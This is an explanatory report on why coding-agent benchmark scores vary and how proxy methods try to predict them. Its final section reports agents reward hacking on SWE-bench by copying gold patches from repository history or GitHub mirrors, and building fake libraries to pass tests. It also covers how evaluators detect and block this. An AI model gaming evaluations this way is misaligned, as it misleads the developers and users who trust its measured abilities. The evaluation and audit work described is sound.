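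The measures of ranking are more informative, but they are uncertain with so few models. A correlation of 0.67 among 14 models has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and the paper gives no error bars. Leaving out the redrawn scores, with the same selection method, lowers the correlation to 0.39, so the result depends heavily on one technical choice. Song and colleagues compare PACE's average pairwise accuracy over the four benchmarks, 84.4%, with the 50% expected from random guessing. But on Verified, PACE puts 78.5% of pairs in the right order, only 6.5 percentage points more than the 72.0% that Lasso achieves with a separate formula they fitted to pairs of models.

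The method may also work with fewer than 100 questions. Over the four benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.83 with 25 questions and 0.81 with 100, and the mean error differed by 0.2 points. With 500 questions, pairwise accuracy rose from 84% to 89%. Since a few questions do almost as well as many, most of the signal probably comes from general ability rather than specific coding skills.

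### Visual puzzles as a test of coding

The 100 questions that PACE selects for Verified support this interpretation. Verified's tasks contain only text and code, but 34 of the questions come from VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from screenshots, and 29 come from VisualPuzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems. Only seven of the 100 involve writing code, and four involve searching it.

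Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions separate the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the 14 can already answer the coding questions. This reason is statistically sound, since a question that every model answers correctly can't help rank them. But it also means that PACE relies on the coincidence that, among these 14 models, those good with images also tended to be good at fixing bugs.

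An even simpler cause may be that some of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5, accept only text. If they fail every visual question, those questions partly measure whether a model accepts images. Most of the models that do are expensive ones from large American companies, which tend to do well on Verified too. The prediction for a strong text-only coding model would then be too low. One such model, MiniMax M2.5, came third in Willison's February ranking, behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

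This matters for one use that Song and colleagues propose, monitoring checkpoints of a single model during training. If a lab adds more software data, the model may get much better at fixing bugs but no better at visual puzzles, and PACE would miss most of the gain. If the lab adds images instead, PACE might predict an improvement on Verified that doesn't happen. Song and colleagues tested only finished models from different families. They warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train on them directly, and they suggest changing the questions from time to time or keeping them private.

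### APTBench and base models

PACE needs a model that can follow instructions, which base models can't do reliably. Qin and colleagues designed APTBench to avoid this problem by using only multiple-choice questions and short completions. Each prompt normally includes three solved examples, so the base model only has to continue the pattern.

Of the 3,727 software questions, 1,668 are about installing research code. The researchers took the installation instructions from 489 repositories and used a language model to make incorrect versions by removing, adding or reordering steps. The base model has to pick the original. In another sub-task, it writes the next command given the previous ones.

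The other 2,059 questions are about fixing issues. Some use successful agent runs that the researchers cut off partway. In the planning questions, the correct option is what the agent decided to do next, and the wrong options are decisions it made later in the run. In the action questions, the base model must write the agent's next command, and only an exact match counts, so a different but equally good command gets no credit.

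The remaining questions come from SWE-bench Lite. The base model has to find the faulty piece of code, recognise a test that reproduces the bug, or pick out the real fix from among failed ones. Picking the fix separates the 14 tested models well, with scores from 24% to 66%. Finding the faulty code hardly separates them, with scores from 22% to 34% when guessing among the four options would give 25%. On the 1,060 questions about recognising the test, every model scored between 21% and 29%. Finding the code and recognising the test together make up a quarter of the average score, and they add mostly noise.

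Qin and colleagues compared base models' APTBench scores with the Verified scores of the finished models built from them. They report a strong positive correlation and a much weaker one for standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, differed by 30 points on Verified.

However, few models support this result. Only six are both among the base models tested on APTBench and in the paper's list for comparing standard benchmarks with agent benchmarks: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Seed-OSS-36B. If the correlation rests on about that many, one unusual model could change it a lot. With six models, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

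GLM-4.5 is such an unusual model. It scored 0.00% on the 241 questions that ask for the next command in an issue-fixing run, while its smaller sibling, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 27% and even the tiny Qwen3-1.7B scored 18%. A capable model that never matches a single command has probably failed for a technical reason, such as the format of its answers or the handling of very long prompts. The average gives each of the eight sub-tasks equal weight, so this one zero has a large effect:

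| Base model | Average over eight sub-tasks | Without the next-command sub-task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 40.3% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 43.6% |

GLM-4.5 ranks below both smaller models on the published average. On Verified, Qin and colleagues put the finished GLM-4.5 in the top group with Kimi K2, while Ludwig and colleagues list Qwen3-8B at 7.6%. A lab that relied on the average without checking the sub-tasks could have abandoned a far better base model.

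Qin and colleagues also found that the correlation with Verified gets stronger when they exclude sub-tasks with very long prompts, and suggest that some base models handle long text badly. The excluded sub-tasks include both the planning and the action questions from issue-fixing runs, so GLM-4.5's zero is removed too. But these questions most resemble an agent's work on Verified. The remaining sub-tasks are mostly about installing software and choosing between finished answers. The researchers excluded the long prompts after seeing the results and tested few models, so the stronger correlation needs to be confirmed on new models.

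Even a perfect test of base models couldn't account for later training. On APTBench's software questions, the base versions of DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 scored 49.2% and 50.0%. On Verified, Qin and colleagues rank the finished V3.1 close to Kimi K2, which scored 65.8% in Moonshot's tests. The best agentic score given above for a finished V3 is 45.4%. The gap of about 20 points must come largely from later training or from differences between scaffolds. APTBench is therefore better suited to comparing base models that will all get the same later training, as in a lab's own experiments, than to predicting the scores of other companies' products.

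### Models unlike the calibration models

A lab usually wants to predict the score of a new model that it hopes will beat the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from a small part of a benchmark, using 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than the simple method of running a random sample of questions and predicting the rest with a regression fitted to earlier models.

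They also found that every method depended on the new model being similar to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the new model was better than any in the calibration set, and none of the existing methods then consistently beat the plain average score on a random sample. The researchers designed a method that did, though its gains were modest and also depended on similarity between models. It predicts the model's result on every question, then corrects the total using the prediction errors on the questions the model attempted. The estimate of 82% from a 50-task subset earlier in this section relies on a similar correction.

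PACE's task is harder than that of those methods because its questions come from other benchmarks. It uses no results from the new model on Verified tasks, so there are no real errors to correct its prediction with. Its test was also fairly easy, because 11 of the 14 models have a close relative in the set, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 was left out, the formula could still be fitted to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out all of one company's models at once, or fitting the formula to older models and predicting newer ones, would have been closer to how a lab would use PACE.

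New models already score higher than the calibration models. A June 2026 copy of the OpenHands Index on Hugging Face lists each model's average over five benchmarks, including the four that PACE predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 71.9 and Opus 4.7 averaged 68.2, while Opus 4.6, the best of the 14 calibration models, averaged 66.7. On Verified, the best published score has risen by 16 points since February 2026, about when the newest calibration models came out.

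PACE would probably underestimate models this strong. Penalising large weights pulls predictions towards the middle of the calibration scores, which lowers the predictions for models near the top. The weighted sum also has a maximum, because no model can get more than full marks on a question. Once a model answers nearly all of the useful questions correctly, its predicted score can hardly rise, even if it gets much better at fixing bugs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 in the calibration set and recommend updating the set regularly. Each update requires full runs of the newest models, so PACE can predict a leading model's score reliably only after a few comparable models have completed the evaluation it is meant to replace.

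## Why do two full runs of the same model give different scores?

A proxy cannot match full runs more closely than full runs match each other. The scores of two full runs of the same model on the same tasks can differ by one point or by more than 25. The large differences come mostly from evaluators' choices, such as the scaffold and the limits on money and time. Hardware and chance usually account for a few points at most. Scores can also differ because the benchmark's software changes over the months.

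### The scaffold

CAIS ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the public part of Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. To check this set-up, it also ran the models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and compared the results with the scores that OpenAI had published:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
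| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Compared with Terminus-2, Codex CLI raised the score of the largest model, GPT-5.4, by 4.2 points and that of the smallest, nano, by 14.7. This cut GPT-5.4's lead over nano from 13.1 points to 2.6. Mini scored 0.9 points above nano with Terminus-2 and 1.4 below it with Codex CLI, though both gaps are small enough to be chance. The older GPT-5 gained the most, about 25 points.

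CAIS's Codex CLI scores are still 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. But independent scores can also be higher than developers' own. With Terminus-2, CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two scores were nearly the same, at 51.4% and 51.6%.

Deng and colleagues' leaderboard has a third score for each company's model, and the three pairs do not agree on which model is better:

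| Who ran it | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, with Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6, by 6.2 |
| Each model's developer | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4, by 4.3 |
| Scale, with mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4, by 7.2 |

The command format each scaffold expects may have contributed to GPT-5.4's low score with Terminus-2. CAIS also stopped agents from finding the real fix in the repository's history or on GitHub, which could have lowered its scores. A lack of special tools cannot explain the low score, because mini-SWE-agent also offers only a command line. The reasoning setting cannot explain it either, because both testers used the same one for GPT-5.4.

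The choice of scaffold can matter just as much on Verified. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found an even larger gap in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, where they ran three open models ten times in each of two scaffolds. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in R2E-Gym, averaged 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The gap between the two models was therefore 32 points in nano-agent but almost disappeared in R2E-Gym. Chance cannot explain this change, because each score is an average of ten runs.

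The scaffold also affects how useful a change in training appears to be. Singhal and colleagues tested the smaller of their two models on Verified in six scaffolds, with and without their extra training stage on software data:

| Scaffold | Without the extra stage | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 63.5% | 3.8 |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 50.0% | 6.7 |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 63.1% | 11.1 |
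| Pi | 45.7% | 59.9% | 14.2 |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 60.9% | 14.9 |
| Codex | 42.1% | 61.1% | 19.0 |

For the larger model, a shorter version of the extra stage raised the OpenHands score by only 0.6 points, from 71.3% to 71.9%, but raised scores in the other five scaffolds by an average of 8.6 points. A lab that had tested only in OpenHands could reasonably have concluded that the extra stage did not improve Verified scores.

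*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) found smaller differences between scaffolds when it tested three recent open models on a corrected, 642-task version of Pro. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between the best and worst of three scaffolds, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their scores had little room to vary. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

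They also calculated how much of the variation in individual results each factor explains. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, while nearly all of the rest was unexplained variation from one attempt to the next. The scaffold's share looks negligible, but it describes single attempts, and a resolve rate averages hundreds of them. Averaging shrinks the unexplained part and leaves the scaffold's effect untouched. The average resolve rate was 93.9%, so the total variance of a single result is 0.939 × 0.061 = 0.057. The scaffold's share of it corresponds to

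√(0.0029 × 0.057) = 0.013, or 1.3 points of resolve rate,

while the unexplained 65% comes to

√(0.65 × 0.057 / 642) = 0.008, or 0.8 points.

Even for these models, then, the choice of scaffold moved the score more than chance did.

### Money, turns and time

Scale's first Pro runs stopped each rollout after $2 of model use or 50 turns. Its developers soon noted that this held the models back and loosened the limits. GPT-5's reasoning effort also went from medium to high, but Deng and colleagues report a score for high effort under the old limits, which separates the two changes:

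| GPT-5 on the public part of Pro | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $2 and 50 turns | Medium | 23.3% |
| $2 and 50 turns | High | 25.9% |
| No spending cap, 250 turns | High | 36.3% |

If nothing else changed, the higher effort added 2.6 points and the looser limits added 10.4. That assumption may be wrong, because Scale's later tables list GPT-5 at 41.8% with the same high effort. Scale had described the uncapped results as initial runs that might be revised.

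Claude Sonnet 4 gained far more from the looser limits, rising from 17.6% to 42.7%. It was 8.3 points behind GPT-5 at high effort under the old limits, but ahead under the new ones by 6.4 or 0.9 points, depending on which GPT-5 score one uses. Under the old limits, 56% of Sonnet 4's failures and 73% of GPT-5's had ended without a patch, compared with 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's.

A spending cap severely restricts long rollouts because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds t tokens, the model has read about t × k² / 2 tokens after k turns, so a 250-turn rollout involves about 25 times as much reading as a 50-turn one. Discounts for previously processed text reduce the cost, but a $2 cap would still be too low for current models. In Dan and colleagues' runs, average spending per task was $2.30 for GPT-6 Astra, $2.90 for the Claude models in Claude Code and $3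 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

How evaluators grade a rollout that reaches its limit can matter as much as the limit itself. Dan and colleagues gave each rollout 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, and 65 of its unfinished patches passed. If the researchers had counted those rollouts as failures, its score would have fallen from 94.9% to 84.7%. By contrast, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps on Verified and marks any rollout that exceeds that limit as unresolved.

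A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is another limit. In Singhal and colleagues' tests of their smaller model on Pro, 4.1% of rollouts failed by filling the window. With the extra training stage, only 0.6% did, and the score rose by 3.5 points. Some of those rollouts would have failed anyway, but part of the improvement probably comes from using fewer tokens rather than writing better fixes.

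### Hardware and the connection to the model

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) is the most detailed study of hardware effects. It mainly uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of varied tasks that an agent completes through a command line. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

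The cause was a memory setting. Container software lets the evaluator set a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and stops any container that exceeds the limit. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so even a brief spike ended the rollout. The official leaderboard used a more lenient service. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six settings, from this strict one to no limit at all:

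| Resources | Container errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the rollouts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could install large libraries and run test suites that need a lot of memory, which let them solve more tasks. In one task, some models begin by installing a full set of data science tools and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and succeed with very little memory. The memory limit therefore affects which models do well on this task.

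The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Scores also seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but Anthropic has not measured this. It advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups, and recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed memory and the hard limit. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, with devising the method that benchmark uses to set its resources.

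More powerful hardware can also lower a score. On some Pro tasks, the test runner started as many parallel workers as the machine allowed. Dan and colleagues saw it start as many as 128 workers on small test files and crash before running any tests, so the patch failed regardless of its quality. They now cap the number of workers at four.

Scores also depend on how the model is accessed. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on Verified from its newer API, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that an open model's score on a set of science questions depended on which company hosted it. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests that came too quickly. In one case, the reasoning effort setting got lost between two services, and GPT-OSS 120B scored the same at low, medium and high effort. An agent makes dozens of requests per task, so it has more chances to run into such faults than a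 model answering one question.

### Chance

Two runs with identical settings still differ, because an agent solves some tasks only part of the time. Let pᵢ be the probability that it solves task i. The standard deviation of its resolve rate from run to run is then

σ = √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N

Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to this sum. Suppose that an agent always solves 350 of Verified's tasks, never solves 50, and solves the other 100 half the time. Each of those 100 adds 0.25, so σ = √25 / 500 = 0.01, or 1 point. This is smaller than the sampling error in the previous section, which also includes variation from the choice of tasks.

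Measured values are close to this example. The scores of Singhal and colleagues' larger model varied by about a point. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts, and found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, so a developer who published only the best run could claim a sizeable improvement that did not exist.

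Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. The runs at temperature 0 still varied about as much as the others. Rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change a token now and then. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

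Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may still get a noisy score and, for some models, one that is much too low.

A few runs can make the noise look smaller than it is. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But the agent solved 17.9% of tasks on average in one attempt and 23.9% in at least one of two. The difference between these figures equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the agent solves task i, so the standard deviation should be √(0.0595 / 300), or 1.4 points. The six scores were probably this close together by luck.

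Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of Verified's tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time. This matters when a developer compares a proxy with a full run task by task, because even two full runs with the same setup disagree on many tasks. For N tasks and a total score with standard deviation σ, the expected share of tasks on which they disagree is 2Nσ², which is 14% on Verified if σ is 1.2 points. In Lin and colleagues' test, Claude Code's results with and without execution differed on 15 tasks in 100, and chance alone could explain nearly all of those differences.

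Chance also limits how accurate a proxy can appear to be. Even a proxy that gave a model's true resolve rate exactly would miss the score of a single full run by about 0.8σ on average, which is 0.8 points if σ is 1 point and 1.2 points if σ is 1.5. Part of PACE's average error of 2.09 points on Verified therefore comes from noise in the full-run scores used to measure that error.

More runs reduce the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

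n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

full runs. With σ = 1.5, a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. At the $595 per run that PACE's developers estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, nine runs of two such agents would cost about $10,700. *Timeout Cascades* calls repeated full runs across dozens of models prohibitively costly, and most published scores come from a single run.

The noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, because few tasks still have uncertain outcomes. At 97% on Verified, σ can be at most √(0.97 × 0.03 / 500), or about 0.8 points. Claude Opus 5 (97.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%) are also 0.8 points apart, so a second run of each could reverse their order.

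### Changes over time

Some tests depend on the date. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues removed several tests from Pro, including some that passed only if the year was 2025. A correct patch that passed those tests in December would have failed them from January 1 until their removal. In January, Deng and colleagues had fixed the scripts for one project whose tests took too long to run, which could also have affected results for evaluators with strict time limits. In Dan and colleagues' version of Pro, 32 tasks still download libraries during testing, so their results depend on external servers.

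Terminal-Bench had similar trouble, and its maintainers changed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that pass rates rose most on tasks where agents had been failing because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or errors in the task description. An agent's scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not comparable, even though both versions have the same number of tasks.

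Version numbers let readers see which scores they can compare. On SWE-bench's "bash-only" leaderboard for Verified, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration. Each result has a version number that matches a release of the scaffold, so anyone can download the exact program. The maintainers fix general faults and clarify the prompt, but they don't tune the setup to raise scores. The version number may change even when nothing relevant to the benchmark has, because the software has other uses.

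The version number accounts for scaffold changes, but it doesn't record the memory available to each container or which company hosted the model. The leaderboard also sets the temperature to 0 for models that allow it, which might put a model like DeepSWE-preview at a large disadvantage.

### Epoch AI's method for Verified

Epoch AI publishes a fuller description of its runs, which makes them a good model for other evaluators. It covers five things:

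- **Prompt.** The model receives the issue, the repository, a list of its tools and its token budget, and an instruction not to change the tests. Epoch AI publishes the full prompt in its logs.
- **Scaffold.** A simple loop lets the model take one action at a time and see the result. The model has a command line and two editing tools, one in the style Anthropic uses and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI labels results from other scaffolds, such as Claude Code, separately.
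- **Tasks.** Besides explaining why it leaves out 16 of the 500, Epoch AI discloses that it corrected the test list of one task that it keeps.
- **Limits.** A model may use 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text that it has already processed. If it exceeds either limit, it must submit its current work. In practice, only models stuck in a loop have done so.
- **Environment.** The containers come from a stated version of SWE-bench's software, 2.1.0. They have no internet access and no project history from after the issue.

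The budget of 20 million tokens is generous, allowing an agent about 200 turns if each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models get an editing tool that they were probably trained to use, which should reduce the kind of disadvantage GPT models had in Terminus-2.

Epoch AI keeps a dated list of changes and states whether it expects each one to affect scores. On 12 February 2026, it released version 2.0.0, which upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits. Scores rose significantly, but because the changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Epoch AI reran the most important models, and its default chart now leaves out all earlier results. It made three smaller updates by 6 March and didn't expect any of them to change existing scores. The list lets readers see that a score from January and one from March aren't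 directly comparable.

The method does not specify how much memory or how many processors each container gets. Anthropic's result on SWE-bench suggests that differences in these resources could shift a score by a point or two, so another group that followed all five parts exactly could still get a slightly different score.

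## What happens when the sandbox lets the agent find the answer?

Every SWE-bench task already has a public solution. An agent that can reach the solution during a rollout can copy it and pass the hidden tests without working out the fix. Researchers count this as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without showing the ability it is supposed to measure. Most of the omissions described so far lower a score or make it noisier, but leaving the solution within reach raises it. Grading cannot detect the copying because the copied patch is correct.

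An agent may be able to find the fix in the repository's history or online. Whoever builds a task's image usually downloads the whole repository and resets its files to the base commit, but the stored history may still contain every later commit, including the one with the gold patch. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix on GitHub.

CAIS found agents using both routes in its rollouts on Pro, and published examples but no count. It then made two repairs in its own copy of the dataset. The first replaces the original history with one that contains only the base commit, and the harness restores the original only for grading. The second blocks five GitHub addresses when the container starts. CAIS warns that the official Pro images in Harbor, the evaluation framework it used, may still lack these repairs, and that the repairs themselves may be incomplete because stronger models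 may find other ways to game the evaluation.

### How often agents copy the fix

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve published counts of how often each model took the fix from the repository's history on SWE-bench Pro. It had a language model review about 90 rollouts for each of ten model configurations, with three attempts at each of 30 random tasks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each took the fix from the history in more than 12% of their rollouts, or about 11 each. These rollouts made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. The rate for Gemini models was around 1%, and the reviewer found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

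Datacurve released these figures along with DeepSWE, its rival to Pro, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults, but it published the rollouts for others to check. The samples are small, and a true rate of about 3% could still produce no cases in 90 rollouts.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a larger audit by Cursor of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. A second model reviewed 731 SWE-bench Pro rollouts without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the rollouts, the agent had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the Git history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the rollouts that passed.

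Some agents start looking for an existing fix because they see signs that the bug is old. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, but used a newer copy of jq installed in the image. The bug did not appear, so the agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Jain also reports more such attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

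### How far scores fall

An agent that copies a fix could often have written one itself, so the share of copied patches overstates the effect on the score. Opus 4.8's copied passes covered about 55% of all Pro tasks, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor closed both routes, so it still solved roughly three quarters of those tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern while repairing Pro. A leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after the team blocked GitHub. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, although a few would probably have failed on any second attempt.

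*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested the history route alone by comparing the public Pro containers with copies that have the same files but no later commits. The first three rows below are Cursor's results, and the others come from this comparison.

| Model on Pro | Routes closed | Score before | Score after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | History and internet | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
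| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | History and internet | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | History and internet | – | – | Under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | History | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | History | – | – | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | History | – | – | 3.3 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, and Cursor says it doesn't consider the model's ordinary Pro score reliable. Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, but the result is more credible because Cursor published the largest drop for its own model.

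The two results for Opus 4.6 conflict. Closing one route lowered its score by 6.9 points in one study, but closing both lowered it by less than 1 point in the other. Different prompts or scaffolds could explain this by making the agent more or less likely to explore the history. Part of the 6.9 points may also be chance, because Opus 4.6 opened the commit containing the gold patch on only 4.67% of tasks. The size of the leak therefore depends on the whole set-up, so a developer cannot correct a model's score in one study by subtracting the drop measured in another.

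Because the drops differ so much between models, closing the routes also changes the ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor ran on Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth because it lost only 0.3 points. The drop also varied with effort for a single model, as Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at maximum. A developer who compares effort settings in an open container could think a model is programming better when it is searching more persistently for the answer.

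### The repair of Verified

The same flaw was found in the original SWE-bench images in 2025. The maintainers responded by removing later commits from the images, and did further clean-up in early 2026. In November 2025, SWE-bench also published a post by John Yang on detecting cheating in Verified submissions, which compares agents' solutions with the real ones. Similarity is weak evidence of cheating on short tasks, though, since almost anyone who fixed Django's username bug, for example, would write the same two lines.

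The repair helps only evaluators who download the new images. IQuestLab first reported 81.4% on Verified for its model IQuest-Coder, using outdated images that exposed later commits. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, IQuestLab then reran it in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%. The difference is 26 tasks, more than chance would usually produce between two runs. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same flaw and a move to the newest images. It adds that training in leaking images can reward a model for looking up fixes, a tendency MiMo's developers saw in an experiment with Qwen3-32B. A model trained this way could also try to look up fixes in any later evaluation.

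The clean-up also missed some images. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code for building SWE-bench Multilingual images removed later history only from Python repositories, although the benchmark consists of repositories in other languages. With the remaining later history removed, none of eight models scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable through either the repository history or web searches.

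### Closing the container

Epoch AI's containers omit only the later commits, so the agent keeps the history that a developer would have had at the time. CAIS and Cursor replace the whole history with a single commit. This is simpler to check, but it also removes legitimate clues, such as the reason for an earlier change. Losing those clues may explain part of a model's drop in score under such a harness.

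Neither method removes other copies of the code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a November paper on training agents, reports that models in its early experiments took fixes from the history on Verified and recovered working code from leftover copies on other tasks. The team had to delete build files, installed versions of the project and duplicate source folders as well as the history.

A list of permitted internet addresses is safer than a list of blocked ones, because a blocklist covers only the sites that somebody thought of. Jain mentions an agent that found hidden tests and a gold patch on a mirror of SWE-bench. Cursor now blocks everything except certain package registries, which agents need for installing libraries. Dan and colleagues permit only the connection to the model. They also turn off web tools that the scaffold runs outside the container, since blocking the container's connection would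 not affect them. With the internet open, 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 rollouts contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository.

Without internet access, some agents that could not download a library built a fake version outside their patch, and the tests passed in the container where they had worked. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a clean container before grading it, and these attempts failed there. A clean container cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorised in training.

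Some evaluators leave the agent a way to find the answer and penalise its use. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval and two commands for reading the commit history. If a scaffold cannot disable those commands, the paper counts any successful rollout that used one as a failure. This takes little work, but it also fails agents that read only old commits or would have solved the task anyway. If Cursor had failed every Opus 4.8 rollout that retrieved the fix, for example, the score would have been about 32%, compared with 73.0% in the closed harness. A score with this penalty therefore reflects how often a model copies as well as how well it programs.

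### Artificial Analysis replaces Pro

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, stopped using Pro in June 2026, a month after Datacurve's report. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that it replaced the index's Pro subset with DeepSWE, whose containers hold only the base commit. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports the same replacement in the firm's Intelligence Index. The version history doesn't give a reason. Given the timing, the leak could have prompted the change, but so could Datacurve's criticism of the accuracy of Pro's tests.

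Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE too. In the repository tasks of its current index, agents can use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if the checks find that the agent looked up the original solution. The firm also publishes the share of passing attempts that lost credit for reward hacking, so readers can see how much the rule affects each benchmark.

### When a loss and a leak cancel out

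A proxy harness can easily have this flaw, because a developer who builds one for speed may download a repository, reset its files and leave internet access on. In an environment-free rollout, the agent then loses points because it can't run the code and gains points because it can find the fix. The two effects are of similar size. Large models mostly lost 3 to 14 points without execution, and the leaks above raised scores by almost nothing to 21 points.

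Suppose a model resolves 70% of tasks in a closed full run. In the proxy, it loses 8 points because it can't run the code, but gains 8 by copying fixes from the repository's history. Its proxy score is also 70%, so the developer concludes that the proxy works. The next model may lose the same 8 points but never look at the history, so it scores 8 points too low. If someone later updates the images to remove those fixes, the first model's score falls to 62% although the model hasn't changed.

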